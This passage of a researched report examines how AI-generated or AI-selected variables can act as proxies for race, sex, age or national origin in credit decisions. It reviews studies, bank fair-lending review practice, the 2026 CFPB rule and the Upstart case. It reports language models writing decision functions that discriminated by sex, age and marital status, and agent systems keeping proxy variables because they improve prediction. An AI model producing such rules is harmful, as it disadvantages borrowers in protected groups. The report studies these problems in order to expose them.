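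Speed does matter, because these systems can produce many variables. KnowFeat generated 52 candidates for the money-laundering data and kept four, but a rival system, FeatLLM, added more than 1,000 to the same table. Reviewing those at 15 minutes each would take over 250 hours. The review work may not carry over to the next model, either. You et al. ran KnowFeat three times on German Credit and got three sets of variables with no names in common. Some may have been the same variable under different names, but a reviewer would still have had to read every set.

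Other current systems select variables in much the same way. *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents propose variables and the program keeps those that do best on held-back data. The program also records which ideas worked, to steer later rounds towards similar ones. If a proxy did well early on, the agents would presumably propose variations of it. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 systems that automate parts of data analysis in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

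The benefit to lenders looks modest so far. On the German Credit dataset, KnowFeat raised AUC from 0.749 to 0.752, well within the margin of error, and Dong and colleagues raised it from 0.756 to 0.775. A lender with richer data might gain more, but it would probably also have more columns that encode protected attributes.

### Telling the model what is protected

A language model that has learned the stereotypes has presumably also learned which attributes are sensitive, and might leave them out if asked. Chen, Tang and Storer tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) by having models write complete decision rules as functions. Each function had to either classify borrowers in German Credit as good or bad risks, predict whether people in the US census extract earned over $50,000, or predict whether defendants in the Compas records would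 reoffend. They collected 100 functions for each combination of dataset and prompt wording.

The researchers tested each function by changing only the protected attribute for each person in the data and checking whether the decision changed. They called a function biased if the decision changed for more than 10% of people, a threshold they acknowledge has no theoretical basis. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's functions that were biased under three prompts. The first let the model select the essential columns. The second required it to list the necessary information before it was given the column names. The third also explained what a protected attribute is and named the one in question.

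| Task and attribute | Free choice of columns | Asked first what it needs | Told the attribute is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Income: age | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Income: sex | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Income: marital status | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| Income: race | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Reoffending: age | 82% | 86% | 0% |
| Reoffending: sex | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Reoffending: race | 7% | 80% | 0% |

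When the prompt required every column, 62% of the credit functions were biased by sex. When Google's Gemini could choose which columns to use, it behaved much like GPT-4o, and 32% of its credit functions were biased by sex. Both models mostly avoided race without being told to, but used age and marital status freely. GPT-4o did not reliably avoid race, however. Asking it first what it needed raised the share of biased reoffending functions from 7% to 80%.

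Telling the models which attribute was protected reduced every figure to zero. Chen and colleagues found that the models then tended to leave that attribute out of the function. Like deleting the column, this can leave proxies in place, and the test can't detect them because it holds every other column fixed. In the census extract, a function that ignored sex but favoured people listed as "husband" would count as unbiased by sex. An organisation that told its model what was protected and then ran this test could get a perfect result while still using proxies.

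Chen and colleagues also tried an automated reviewer. One language model wrote a function, another audited it, and a third revised it, for up to five rounds. The auditor was given the function's measured bias, which human reviewers rarely have. Even with that measurement, the share of income functions biased by age fell only from 99% to 47%, while the share biased by sex fell from 78% to 4%.

### People choosing between proposed variables

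*Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system in which people help choose variables. A language model only proposes them, and a statistical model estimates how much each would improve predictions and how uncertain that estimate is. When the two leading candidates are too close to separate and the uncertainty is large enough to justify interrupting someone, the system shows both to a person, who judges which is better. That judgment shifts the estimates but doesn't dictate the choice.

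They tested it on 31 machine-learning engineers, researchers and graduate students, who worked with data on airline passengers' satisfaction. One group used this system, another directed the language model with written instructions, and a third used a version in which the language model decided when to consult them. Those using the full system got better predictions than those giving instructions. They also finished faster than both other groups and reported less mental effort.

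The participants judged only usefulness, and nobody asked them whether a variable was fair or whom it might disadvantage. Before judging, they saw a chart of how much each original column contributed to predictions, which would draw attention to strong predictors regardless of why they were strong. In the larger benchmark tests, GPT-4o replaced the human. Its instructions were to favour variables that built on important columns and to mark down those that were noisy or duplicated others, with no mention of protected groups.

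The study therefore provides no evidence on whether people can catch proxies, but its format might be useful for catching them. A reviewer may find it easier to say which of two variables reveals more about a person's sex than to say whether a single variable is a proxy.

### A pattern first, a name later

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, began with a pattern that had no name, unlike the variables so far, which a language model had put into words. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a neural network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mugshot alone. The mugshot accounted for up to half of the variation in the decisions that was predictable from the available data.

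The network outputs a number for each face but doesn't explain what produced it. To find out, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network that generates realistic artificial faces. They altered a generated face in small steps, each in the direction that most changed the predicted chance of detention. This gave them pairs of faces that looked similar but had very different predictions.

The researchers showed such pairs to people who knew nothing about how the network worked and asked them to describe the difference. According to Bocconi University's *when well groomed face keeps you out jail*, more than 30% of the participants said that one face looked "well groomed". When the researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, they got a second description, "heavy-faced", meaning a wider or fuller face. Other people then rated real mugshots for both qualities. Judges were less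 likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced.

An obvious worry is that the network had simply learned to recognise race, age or sex. Ludwig and Mullainathan addressed it at each stage:

- **The prediction.** An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, reports that the mugshot remained highly predictive after controls for race, skin colour, other demographics and the facial features that psychologists had previously emphasised.
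- **The face pairs.** Altering a face without restrictions could make it older, or change its apparent sex, and participants would naturally name that. The researchers separated out such known differences so that the pairs would vary in something else.
- **The named features.** Grooming and facial fullness still correlated with detention after the analysis allowed for demographics and known psychological factors.

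The Federal Reserve applied the same reasoning to credit scores, and it supports a similar conclusion here. The two features distinguish between people of the same race, age and sex, so they aren't merely stand-ins for those attributes, though they may still be more common in some groups than in others. Controlling for demographics also can't rule out that the features stand in for attributes nobody recorded. Someone may look unkempt because of mental illness or homelessness, and disability is a protected attribute in many areas of law.

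The features describe what influences judges, which may have little to do with whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. If a court trained software on past decisions to recommend whom to jail, the software would probably reproduce the judges' preference for well-groomed defendants. Defendants could also game the software, since a shave and a haircut wouldn't make them any safer to release.

Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither ordinary people nor experts were already aware of these features, even tacitly, which may be the most relevant finding for a reviewer. *Algorithmic Behavioral Science* reports that people who tried to guess from the mugshots who would go to jail did significantly worse than the network. But participants could describe the difference once they had pairs of faces that isolated it. A reviewer might likewise miss a proxy in the raw data but recognise it in a good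 side-by-side comparison, although people can't name some patterns, such as race in chest X-rays, even with help.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva and colleagues (2025) left the naming to a language model. Their method breaks texts, such as news headlines and congressional speeches, into numerical patterns, only a few of which are active in any one text. It then selects the patterns that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click. A language model compares texts where a pattern is strong with texts where it is absent and writes a short description of the pattern. To check the description, the researchers have a language model apply it to other texts and see whether it picks out those where the pattern is strong.

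That check catches names that don't fit, but a variable whose name fits perfectly can still be a proxy. Suppose an employer ran the method on job applications and got a pattern described as "mentions voluntary work with children". The description could be accurate for every application, and the pattern could still predict past hiring decisions mainly because more women than men mention such work.

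### How a sensible name can hide a proxy

The simplest way is for the name to leave something out. Li and colleagues list "LIFESTYLE_RISK_BALANCE_ENHANCED", which helps to predict diabetes, as an example from their system. It adds up fruit, vegetables and exercise, then divides by a total that includes smoking, heavy drinking and whether the person had gone without seeing a doctor because of the cost. Being unable to afford a doctor is not a lifestyle choice. In a model that set insurance prices, including it would count poverty as an unhealthy habit, and poverty often differs by race. A reviewer would have to read the code to notice this. Anyone who sorted variables by name would probably put this one with diet and exercise.

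Even a complete reason can mislead, because it may not be why the variable works. The language model writes the reason before the program tests the variable, and the test measures only whether predictions improve. The credit experience ratio might improve them because experienced borrowers manage debt better, or because recent immigrants in that lender's data defaulted more often for something unrelated to credit experience, such as insecure jobs. AUC could improve by the same amount in either case. A reviewer who sees a correct AUC figure next to a plausible reason could easily take the figure as proof of the reason.

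Sources don't solve this. When You and colleagues withheld the library of rules and expert opinions and gave the language model only the column names and basic statistics, its variables did almost as well overall, and very slightly better on the money-laundering data. Sources may make a variable easier to explain, but these results give little reason to think the sources account for its predictive power.

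Another difficulty is that a name people add afterwards may not cover everything the variable measures. Suppose an employer trains a network on video interviews, and a study like Ludwig and Mullainathan's finds that the network responds to grooming. A reviewer might approve "well groomed" as a variable for a job that involves meeting customers. If the employer then uses the network's own score, it is using everything the network found in the pixels, including anything nobody managed to name, which could include race. The employer could avoid this by having people rate candidates' grooming and using those ratings instead, although the raters might be prejudiced too.

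None of these studies gave reviewers a set of AI-proposed variables with known proxies among them, so none measures how often reviewers catch proxies or wrongly flag other variables. The table of doctors and nurses comes closest, but the people who spotted that proxy had built the dataset to produce it. A proper test would need a language model to write its usual name and reason for each planted proxy, since reviewers could otherwise recognize the planted ones by what was missing. Giving half the reviewers the same variables with the code but no reasons would show whether the reasons help people find proxies or make them less likely to look.

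## How bank reviewers sort variables

For decades, US banks have paid people to look for proxies. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical account of how they do it, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination.

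Interviewees said lenders do this work mainly because federal examiners inspect them routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. Employers face much less routine inspection, because the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law mostly waits for complaints. One bank lawyer worried more about examiners than about lawsuits, because "we go through fair lending exams all the time". A vendor said lenders do the work because they're afraid of regulation.

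### From a risk rating to a coloured list

Staff begin by rating the risk of the model as a whole, based on what it does. They review a model that approves or prices loans much more closely than one whose output hardly affects customers.

A reviewer then reads the list of variables and checks whether any of them states a protected attribute and whether each one is, in one interviewee's words, "intuitively related to credit worthiness". The second check would probably exclude the viewing habits that Prince and Schwarcz expect models to fall back on, because nobody could explain what they have to do with repaying a loan. It is much less useful for catching a proxy when there is a sensible reason to link it to repayment.

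After the reading, staff run a statistical check for variables that are highly correlated with a protected attribute. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often record the results of both checks in coloured lists. Models may not use variables on the red list. Those on the yellow list need more analysis, and those on the green list have a clear and defensible connection with credit.

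Most lenders would presumably put postcode on the red list, given its history, and credit score on the green list. The credit experience ratio, which divides the length of someone's credit history by their years of adulthood, is harder to place. A reviewer who read the code would notice that it uses age, a protected attribute. But US credit law lets a scoring system consider age if the system is statistically sound, so the ratio might go on the yellow list while an analyst checked how it treated older applicants. If the analyst found no problem, the ratio would move to the green list, and reviewers would have had little reason to consider its effect on immigrants.

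The lists save time, but they work best for variables that lenders reuse. A variable that software has just invented isn't on any list. The lists also don't reveal complex proxies, because reviewers colour variables one at a time.

### Testing the whole model

Models with the highest risk rating also get a disparate impact test, which measures the model's results for each group. The table shows three common measures for the invented lender with 1,000 applicants, first if it relies on area N alone and then if it relies on credit scores alone.

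| Measure | Area N | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio: group A's approval rate divided by group B's | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Marginal effect: difference between the two approval rates | 60 points | 30 points |
| Standardised mean difference: gap in average predicted risk, in standard deviations | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Area N does worse on every measure, but the figures don't show that credit scores predict default within each group, while living in N does not.

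One lawyer's bank uses a different test. It compares the default rates a model predicts for Black and white borrowers with the rates the bank has seen in the past, and treats the model as low-risk if the predicted gap between the groups is no wider than the past gap. A model that used only area N, a pure proxy, would pass, because it predicts a gap of 3.6 percentage points when the true gap is ten.

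If a model has a disparate impact, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described doing this with "drop-one" analysis. Staff remove one variable, retrain the model and measure how much the gap between groups shrinks and how much accuracy falls. Then they put the variable back and remove the next one.

This works when a single variable causes the problem. But suppose the lender's files also record each applicant's nearest bank branch, and everyone in N, and nobody else, uses the same branch. Dropping either the area or the branch alone changes nothing, because the model gets the same information from the other. To check every pair in a model with 500 variables, the lender would have to train nearly 125,000 versions.

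A few firms do much more. Some train thousands of versions of a model with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within one or two per cent of the original. One engineer's firm used an adversarial method, in which two neural networks train against each other, and found it far more effective than dropping variables. But a former regulator said that companies generally do no more than drop or change variables, even though most interviewees thought complex models needed newer methods.

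### Testing for race without knowing anyone's race

The correlation check and the disparate impact test both require data on who belongs to which group. Outside mortgage lending, most lenders have only estimates of race. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial make-up of people in the census with the applicant's surname. It then adjusts those percentages for the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, which gives a probability for each race.

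Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A. If an applicant with that surname lives in area N, where most residents belong to A, the probability that the applicant belongs to A rises to 63%. If the applicant lives elsewhere, it falls to 10%.

Estimates like these expose some proxies better than others. In an extreme case, suppose the lender had only addresses, and treated each resident of N as 80% likely to belong to A and everyone else as 20% likely. It would measure the link between area and group exactly, but badly underestimate the link between credit scores and group. Suppose 60% of A and 30% of B actually have low scores, a gap of 30 points. If, within each group, low scores are as common in N as elsewhere, the lender would measure a gap of only 11 points.

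Adding surnames improves the estimate and reduces this weakness, but doesn't remove it. The method still works best on proxies that operate through neighbourhoods, which reviewers already suspect. A variable that tracks race in other ways will usually look less harmful than it is.

Lenders don't even have estimates for most other protected attributes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers religion, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the use of certain consumer rights. One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex, and that firms weren't very interested in the rest because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing". So lenders would probably never test the credit experience ratio for discrimination by national origin. A test on estimated race and ethnicity might pick up part of the problem, but recent immigrants are only a fraction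 of each group it measures.

Black and colleagues think the availability of BISG has also discouraged lenders from asking borrowers about their race, even where the law allows it.

### Why model builders don't see the results

Many banks separate the people who build a model from the people who test it for discrimination. They call the builders the "first line of defence" and the testers the "second line". Typically, only the testers are allowed to see demographic data.

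Lenders keep testing separate from model building mainly because they fear committing disparate treatment. One engineer said nobody wanted a builder "putting race or ethnicity, or anything like that in a model". Many lenders believe the law forbids any use of protected attributes during development, even to make a model fairer. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but found that it shaped lenders' practices. Separation also keeps the testing independent of people who want their model approved.

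However, it makes problems harder to fix. At some banks the builders can't see the test results either. One engineer said builders were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another wanted builders to consider fairness from the start, made little progress with the second line, and left the company partly for that reason.

Some banks are relaxing the rule. One gives builders an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anybody's race. It limits how often they can use the tool, because a builder who tried 150 versions of a model, changing a variable each time, could work out which variables track race. The bank regards that as a back door to the demographic data, but a builder would need the same information to recognise a proxy.

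When separate teams build and test a model, each has only part of the evidence about a variable proposed by AI. The builders have the code and the language model's reason for the variable, but can't see who scores low. The testers can estimate who scores low, but have to learn from the builders what the variable does. A lawyer said that explaining a model to another team takes "a lot of time".

### Unsettled thresholds, and who has the last word

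No regulator has said how strong a correlation should be to put a variable on the red list. Sharma observes that lenders like to class proxies as low, medium or high, but that it isn't clear how to set thresholds that work across demographic groups. Sharma proposes a formal test to replace these judgements.

Lenders also differ in how much accuracy they will give up for a fairer model, and some will give up none. One vendor described model builders who argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that the same lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, and asked why such a small loss should matter only when the purpose was to reduce discrimination.

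A lender that accepts no loss in predictive performance will keep any proxy that improves its model even slightly, unless another variable can make up the difference. The credit experience ratio raised AUC by only 0.003, but such a lender would keep it even if a tester found that it disadvantaged immigrants.

The fair lending team can usually only advise. An executive may decide that a fairer model isn't worth the cost, and accept the legal risk of using the original. The team then often writes a memo for regulators, listing the variables, the test results, any alternatives and the business justification for the disparity. One engineer said a lender might argue, for example, that Black applicants have lower credit scores because Black borrowers have defaulted more often. The invented lender could defend area N the same way, since members of A do default more often.

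One lawyer's bank often runs no statistical test on models built from ordinary credit data. The bank considers using these variables standard practice and isn't sure what it would change if it found a disparity.

How often reviewers are right remains unknown. Black and colleagues described the reviewers' work but didn't check their decisions, so they report no hit rate or false-alarm rate. They didn't interview anyone from smaller lenders, and legal caution may have led some interviewees to leave things out. The interviewees were frank about weak methods, which makes their description more believable, but they probably couldn't have supplied these rates, because lenders don't know which proxies they missed. Examiners' findings are confidential, so published reports like those from an outside monitor at Upstart are rare.

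### What the 2026 federal rule changed

Since the interviews, the federal government has removed one of the main legal reasons for this work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 these rules had included a warning that a lender's practice could be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

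The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in effect since 21 July 2026, deletes that language and states that the Act doesn't provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Lenders are still liable for a neutral-looking variable that works as a proxy, but only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute.

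The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under several other laws, giving great weight to phrases about the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. According to the bureau, earlier regulators relied only on what congressional committees had written about the Act.

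The bureau also argued that disparate impact pushes lenders to watch how their policies affect each race and adjust them, and that doing so may itself be unconstitutional discrimination. A similar fear led banks to keep demographic data away from model builders. The bureau added that the old rule discouraged innovation and could burden AI models that might extend credit to more people.

Critics think the bureau has misread the Act. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the credit law, and regulators of both parties accepted that view for nearly 50 years.

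The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis, that it does, and two have assumed so without deciding.

Opponents of the rule also told the bureau that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decisions. The bureau answered that lenders would still be liable for using neutral policies as proxies or pretexts. That covers a variable someone chose to discriminate with, but not one that software kept because it predicted default, if nobody wanted to disadvantage anyone.

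### Lawsuits and state law

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May. Its plaintiffs include private companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continued. In a later update, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

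The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them, and NCLC announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The suit challenges the rule's end to disparate impact liability and two of its other changes, including weaker limits on discouraging people from applying. The rule stays in force unless a court sets it aside.

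Other laws still prohibit disparate impact in some kinds of lending. The table summarises the position while the rule stands.

| Type of loan | Proxy used with intent to discriminate | Proxy used without intent |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home equity loan | Illegal under both federal acts | Can be illegal under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | Illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Can be illegal under some state laws; under the federal act only if a court rejects the bureau's reading |

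The protection for mortgages comes from a 2015 Supreme Court decision. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC notes that borrowers could still sue under the Fair Housing Act itself.

In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* of September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states restated that civil rights law covers unjustified effects as well as intentional discrimination. They said that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that organisations are responsible for making sure their policies are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, but it warns lenders in those states that the federal rule is not the whole of the law.

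*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reported on 4 September that the association had asked a federal court to strike down the state's rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If the court accepted that argument, lenders could try it against similar laws in other states.

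### Whether it still pays to look

Lenders had a good reason to search for proxies under the old rule, because they could be liable for one they had never noticed. The new rule requires the bureau to show intent. A lender that never tests a variable has no record of knowing that the variable tracks race, but if it runs the test, finds a strong correlation and keeps the variable anyway, an opponent could use the record. That record wouldn't prove intent, because knowing about an effect is different from wanting it, but a cautious lawyer might prefer that it didn't exist. Even before the new rule, one lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk.

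Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It expects lenders to save money on testing and auditing models for disparate impact, and accepts that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or pay more for it.

The bureau also expects other laws to limit both effects. Mortgage lenders still have reason to test, as do lenders in states that enforce their own disparate impact laws. A national bank may find it simpler to keep one procedure for all its loans than a different one in each state. One commenter predicted that bank compliance programmes would hardly change.

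The interviews give more reason for concern, because the people who did this work credited examiners far more than lawsuits. Even before it changed the rule, the bureau had said it wouldn't carry out bias assessments based only on statistical evidence. A borrower can still sue, but first has to suspect a variable that the lender may not have examined. A vendor who worked with insurers saw no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would start only if the law required it.

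Lawyers writing for Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expect lenders to look harder for disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, and to do less disparate impact testing under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Reviewers might then read each variable more closely, which would help them catch a postcode or a variable with a suspicious name. It would help less with variables that software proposes, because the reasons given for them usually sound innocent and their effects appear only in the results.

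## School data in loan decisions: Upstart and Earnest

Two American lenders that used data about borrowers' schools are unusually well documented. Upstart runs an online platform that approves and prices personal loans for banks, and it let an outside monitor test its model for about three years. Earnest, a student loan company, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General in July 2025 over how it had decided who could borrow.

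### Why a lender asks about school

Lenders usually judge applicants by their credit history, but many people have too little. Relman Colfax, the law firm that became Upstart's monitor, cites a 2017 estimate that 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had records too thin or too old to score. Lenders commonly refuse these people, who then can't build a record. Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white or Asian Americans to have too little credit history.

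Alternative data, meaning information from outside the traditional credit file, might help lenders assess applicants with little credit history. If a recent graduate has only one credit card, a lender could also consider the graduate's degree and the average earnings of people from the same college, which are a clue to what the graduate will earn. Another clue is the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often the college's former students default on their loans.

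Both figures describe other people, and the racial makeup of colleges varies greatly. Historically Black colleges make up 3% of four-year colleges in the United States but produce 27% of the country's Black graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A typical white family has nearly ten times the wealth of a typical Black family. Graduates of a mostly Black college are therefore less likely to have parents who can cover a missed payment, which could raise the college's default rate. A lender that used the rate would count it against every graduate, including those with rich parents.

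To that extent, the default rate works like area N. But some colleges may also raise their graduates' earnings more than others do, in which case the rate would help predict default within each racial group, as a credit score does.

Officials objected to lenders' use of school default rates long before either of these cases. In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's Attorney General, compared the practice to redlining and said lenders were judging students by their "school neighborhood". The CFPB criticised it in 2012, and in 2014 another federal regulator barred the student lender Sallie Mae from continuing it.

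### The figures Upstart gave the regulator

Upstart opened its platform in 2014. Its model combined ordinary credit data with the applicant's college, degree and job, and people without a credit score could qualify through their education. In 2017 Upstart asked the CFPB for a "no-action letter", a non-binding statement that the regulator does not currently intend to take action against a product. The bureau granted one that September for three years, but the terms left the bureau free to supervise or investigate the company (CFPB, 2017).

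Upstart had to report test results in return, and the bureau published a summary in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and approved borrowers' interest rates were 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. People with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were about twice as likely to be approved.

These figures are the main evidence in this case that alternative data widen access to credit. They came from Upstart, and the bureau didn't replicate them. According to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, the traditional model was a hypothetical one that used ordinary application and credit-file data and no machine learning. Upstart's model differed in both data and method, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from education data. An earlier test, in Upstart's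 2017 application, found an average interest rate of 16.7% under Upstart's model and 23.4% under the traditional one, but the sample consisted of people who had already taken Upstart loans, whom its model had presumably rated well.

Upstart also reported that about 36% of its borrowers had no college degree and that 45.5% had low or moderate incomes. These figures don't show whether the education variables helped those borrowers or whether something else in the model did.

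Wider access can also leave the relative gap between groups as large as before. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 27% more of each. The rates rise to about 51% and 38%, but Black applicants are still only three-quarters as likely as white applicants to be approved.

The CFPB issued a second letter in 2020 and withdrew it in June 2022. The bureau said Upstart had requested the withdrawal because it wanted to change its models.

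### One applicant, many colleges

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit, made the first public challenge to Upstart's use of school data. Its civil rights counsel, Kat Welbeck, told KPBS (2020) that lenders' interest in where applicants went to college had "raised some alarm flags". The Center had no access to Upstart's model, so it used the company's website to request loan offers for an invented applicant. He was 24, lived in New York, worked as a financial analyst and earned $50,000 a year. The Center changed only his college between requests.

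In *Educational Redlining*, published in February 2020, it reported three of the results, all for a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt.

| College | Extra cost over the life of the loan, compared with New York University |
|---|---|
| New York University | – |
| New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving institution | $1,724 |
| Howard University, a historically Black university | $3,499 |

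The Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* discusses Upstart and gives a similar example from Wells Fargo, which charged a hypothetical community college student $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college.

Upstart objected to the method. The Center had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one real person's credit report. Upstart said both the report and its model had changed in that time and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants, and that no two real people would match on all of the model's more than 1,500 variables. The Center replied that any relevant changes in the credit score fell outside the period its findings covered.

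Even if Upstart was right about the changes, the other half of the difference would still remain, about $1,750 for the Howard graduate. The last objection is weak too, because the purpose of such a test is to hold everything else constant. The point about Howard's rank is stronger, because if Howard came out near the middle, several other colleges did worse, and three published examples can't show that historically Black colleges did badly as a group.

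The Center showed that the applicant's college affected the loan's price or, in the terms of Weerts and colleagues, that the model used the variable. Paired applications can't show why the variable was useful to Upstart. Finding that out would require repayment records for borrowers of each race, which no outsider had.

Democratic senators wrote to Upstart soon afterwards, and the company explained that its model grouped colleges by the average admission test scores of their new students, rather than using the colleges' names. The price of a loan therefore depended partly on how well other people had done in an exam at about 18. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office warned in a review that this could discriminate, because minority students are concentrated in colleges with lower average scores.

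Upstart dropped the test scores that year and began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A mostly Black college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

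The adjustment covers over 400 colleges, but a college where 60% of students are Hispanic does not qualify, even though the federal threshold for a Hispanic-serving institution is 25%. Upstart said that thresholds that low would have covered too many institutions, including much of the University of California.

### A proxy test without the variables' names

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax to test the model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) lists the education variables available to it:

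- average income of graduates of the applicant's college
- average income of graduates in the applicant's field (not in use by February 2021)
- highest level of education
- year of the most recent degree
- attendance at a coding bootcamp (not in use by February 2021)
- attendance at a bootcamp whose quality Upstart had reviewed

The monitor read the full list of variables and concluded only that none was a protected attribute. When its analysts tested the variables statistically for race and national origin, they saw generic labels instead of names, so they couldn't trust a variable just because its name sounded sensible.

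They began by training simpler models to predict each borrower's group from all of Upstart's variables. They scored these models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of a group and mislabels fewer other people. They compared the scores with those from random guessing in proportion to each group's size. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) extended the test to sex and age.

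| Predicting | Random guessing | Best model using Upstart's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Whether the borrower is 62 or older | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter, though it had set no threshold for this. It also scored each variable separately. None exceeded the monitor's limit for race or sex, but some did for age, including the year of the borrower's most recent degree. Anyone reading the list would have suspected that variable of being a proxy for age.

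The analysts then retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without the suspect variables. A variable that only separates old from young should be useless within either group. Removing these variables made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one group, so they weren't acting solely as proxies for age. This test applies the Federal Reserve's reasoning about credit scores to a complex model.

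The monitor defined a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its link with the protected attribute. If a variable has even a small effect within an age group, its value doesn't come solely from its link with age, but it is harder to rule out that it comes largely from that link. The same variable might well count as a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's wording, "at least in part".

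Reading the variable name "graduation year" led to a change that the statistics hadn't required. Upstart already capped some time-related variables, so that more years made no difference beyond a certain point. With a cap of 20 years, for example, people who graduated 25 and 45 years ago would get the same value. The monitor recommended a stricter cap for graduation year, and Upstart agreed. The monitor said it made the recommendation because people tend to see non-traditional variables as riskier, not because of its test results.

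Despite the clean result for race, the monitor could have missed a proxy. It had only BISG estimates of race, which can make a proxy look weaker than it is. Its data also covered only people who had received loans, so if a variable had kept many Black applicants from getting loans, the test would not have included them.

The monitor also had difficulty testing for complex proxies, which are combinations of variables that together act as a proxy for race. One of its simpler models could combine variables, and it predicted race no better than one that couldn't, which is some evidence against a strong complex proxy. But the monitor couldn't see which combinations Upstart's own model formed, and said it could not rule out that some were proxies.

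It also tested the model only after Upstart had replaced the test scores and adjusted the graduate incomes, and it didn't measure the effect of those changes. Nobody outside the company tested whether the variable behind the 2020 complaint was a proxy for race.

### Lower approval rates, and a dispute over accuracy

In its other main test, the monitor looked for any group whose approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's, a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule. Black applicants' approval rate fell below that limit in early 2021, and again in later data up to early 2022. Women's approval rates were also lower than men's, but within the limit. Differences in interest rates were within the monitor's limits for every group.

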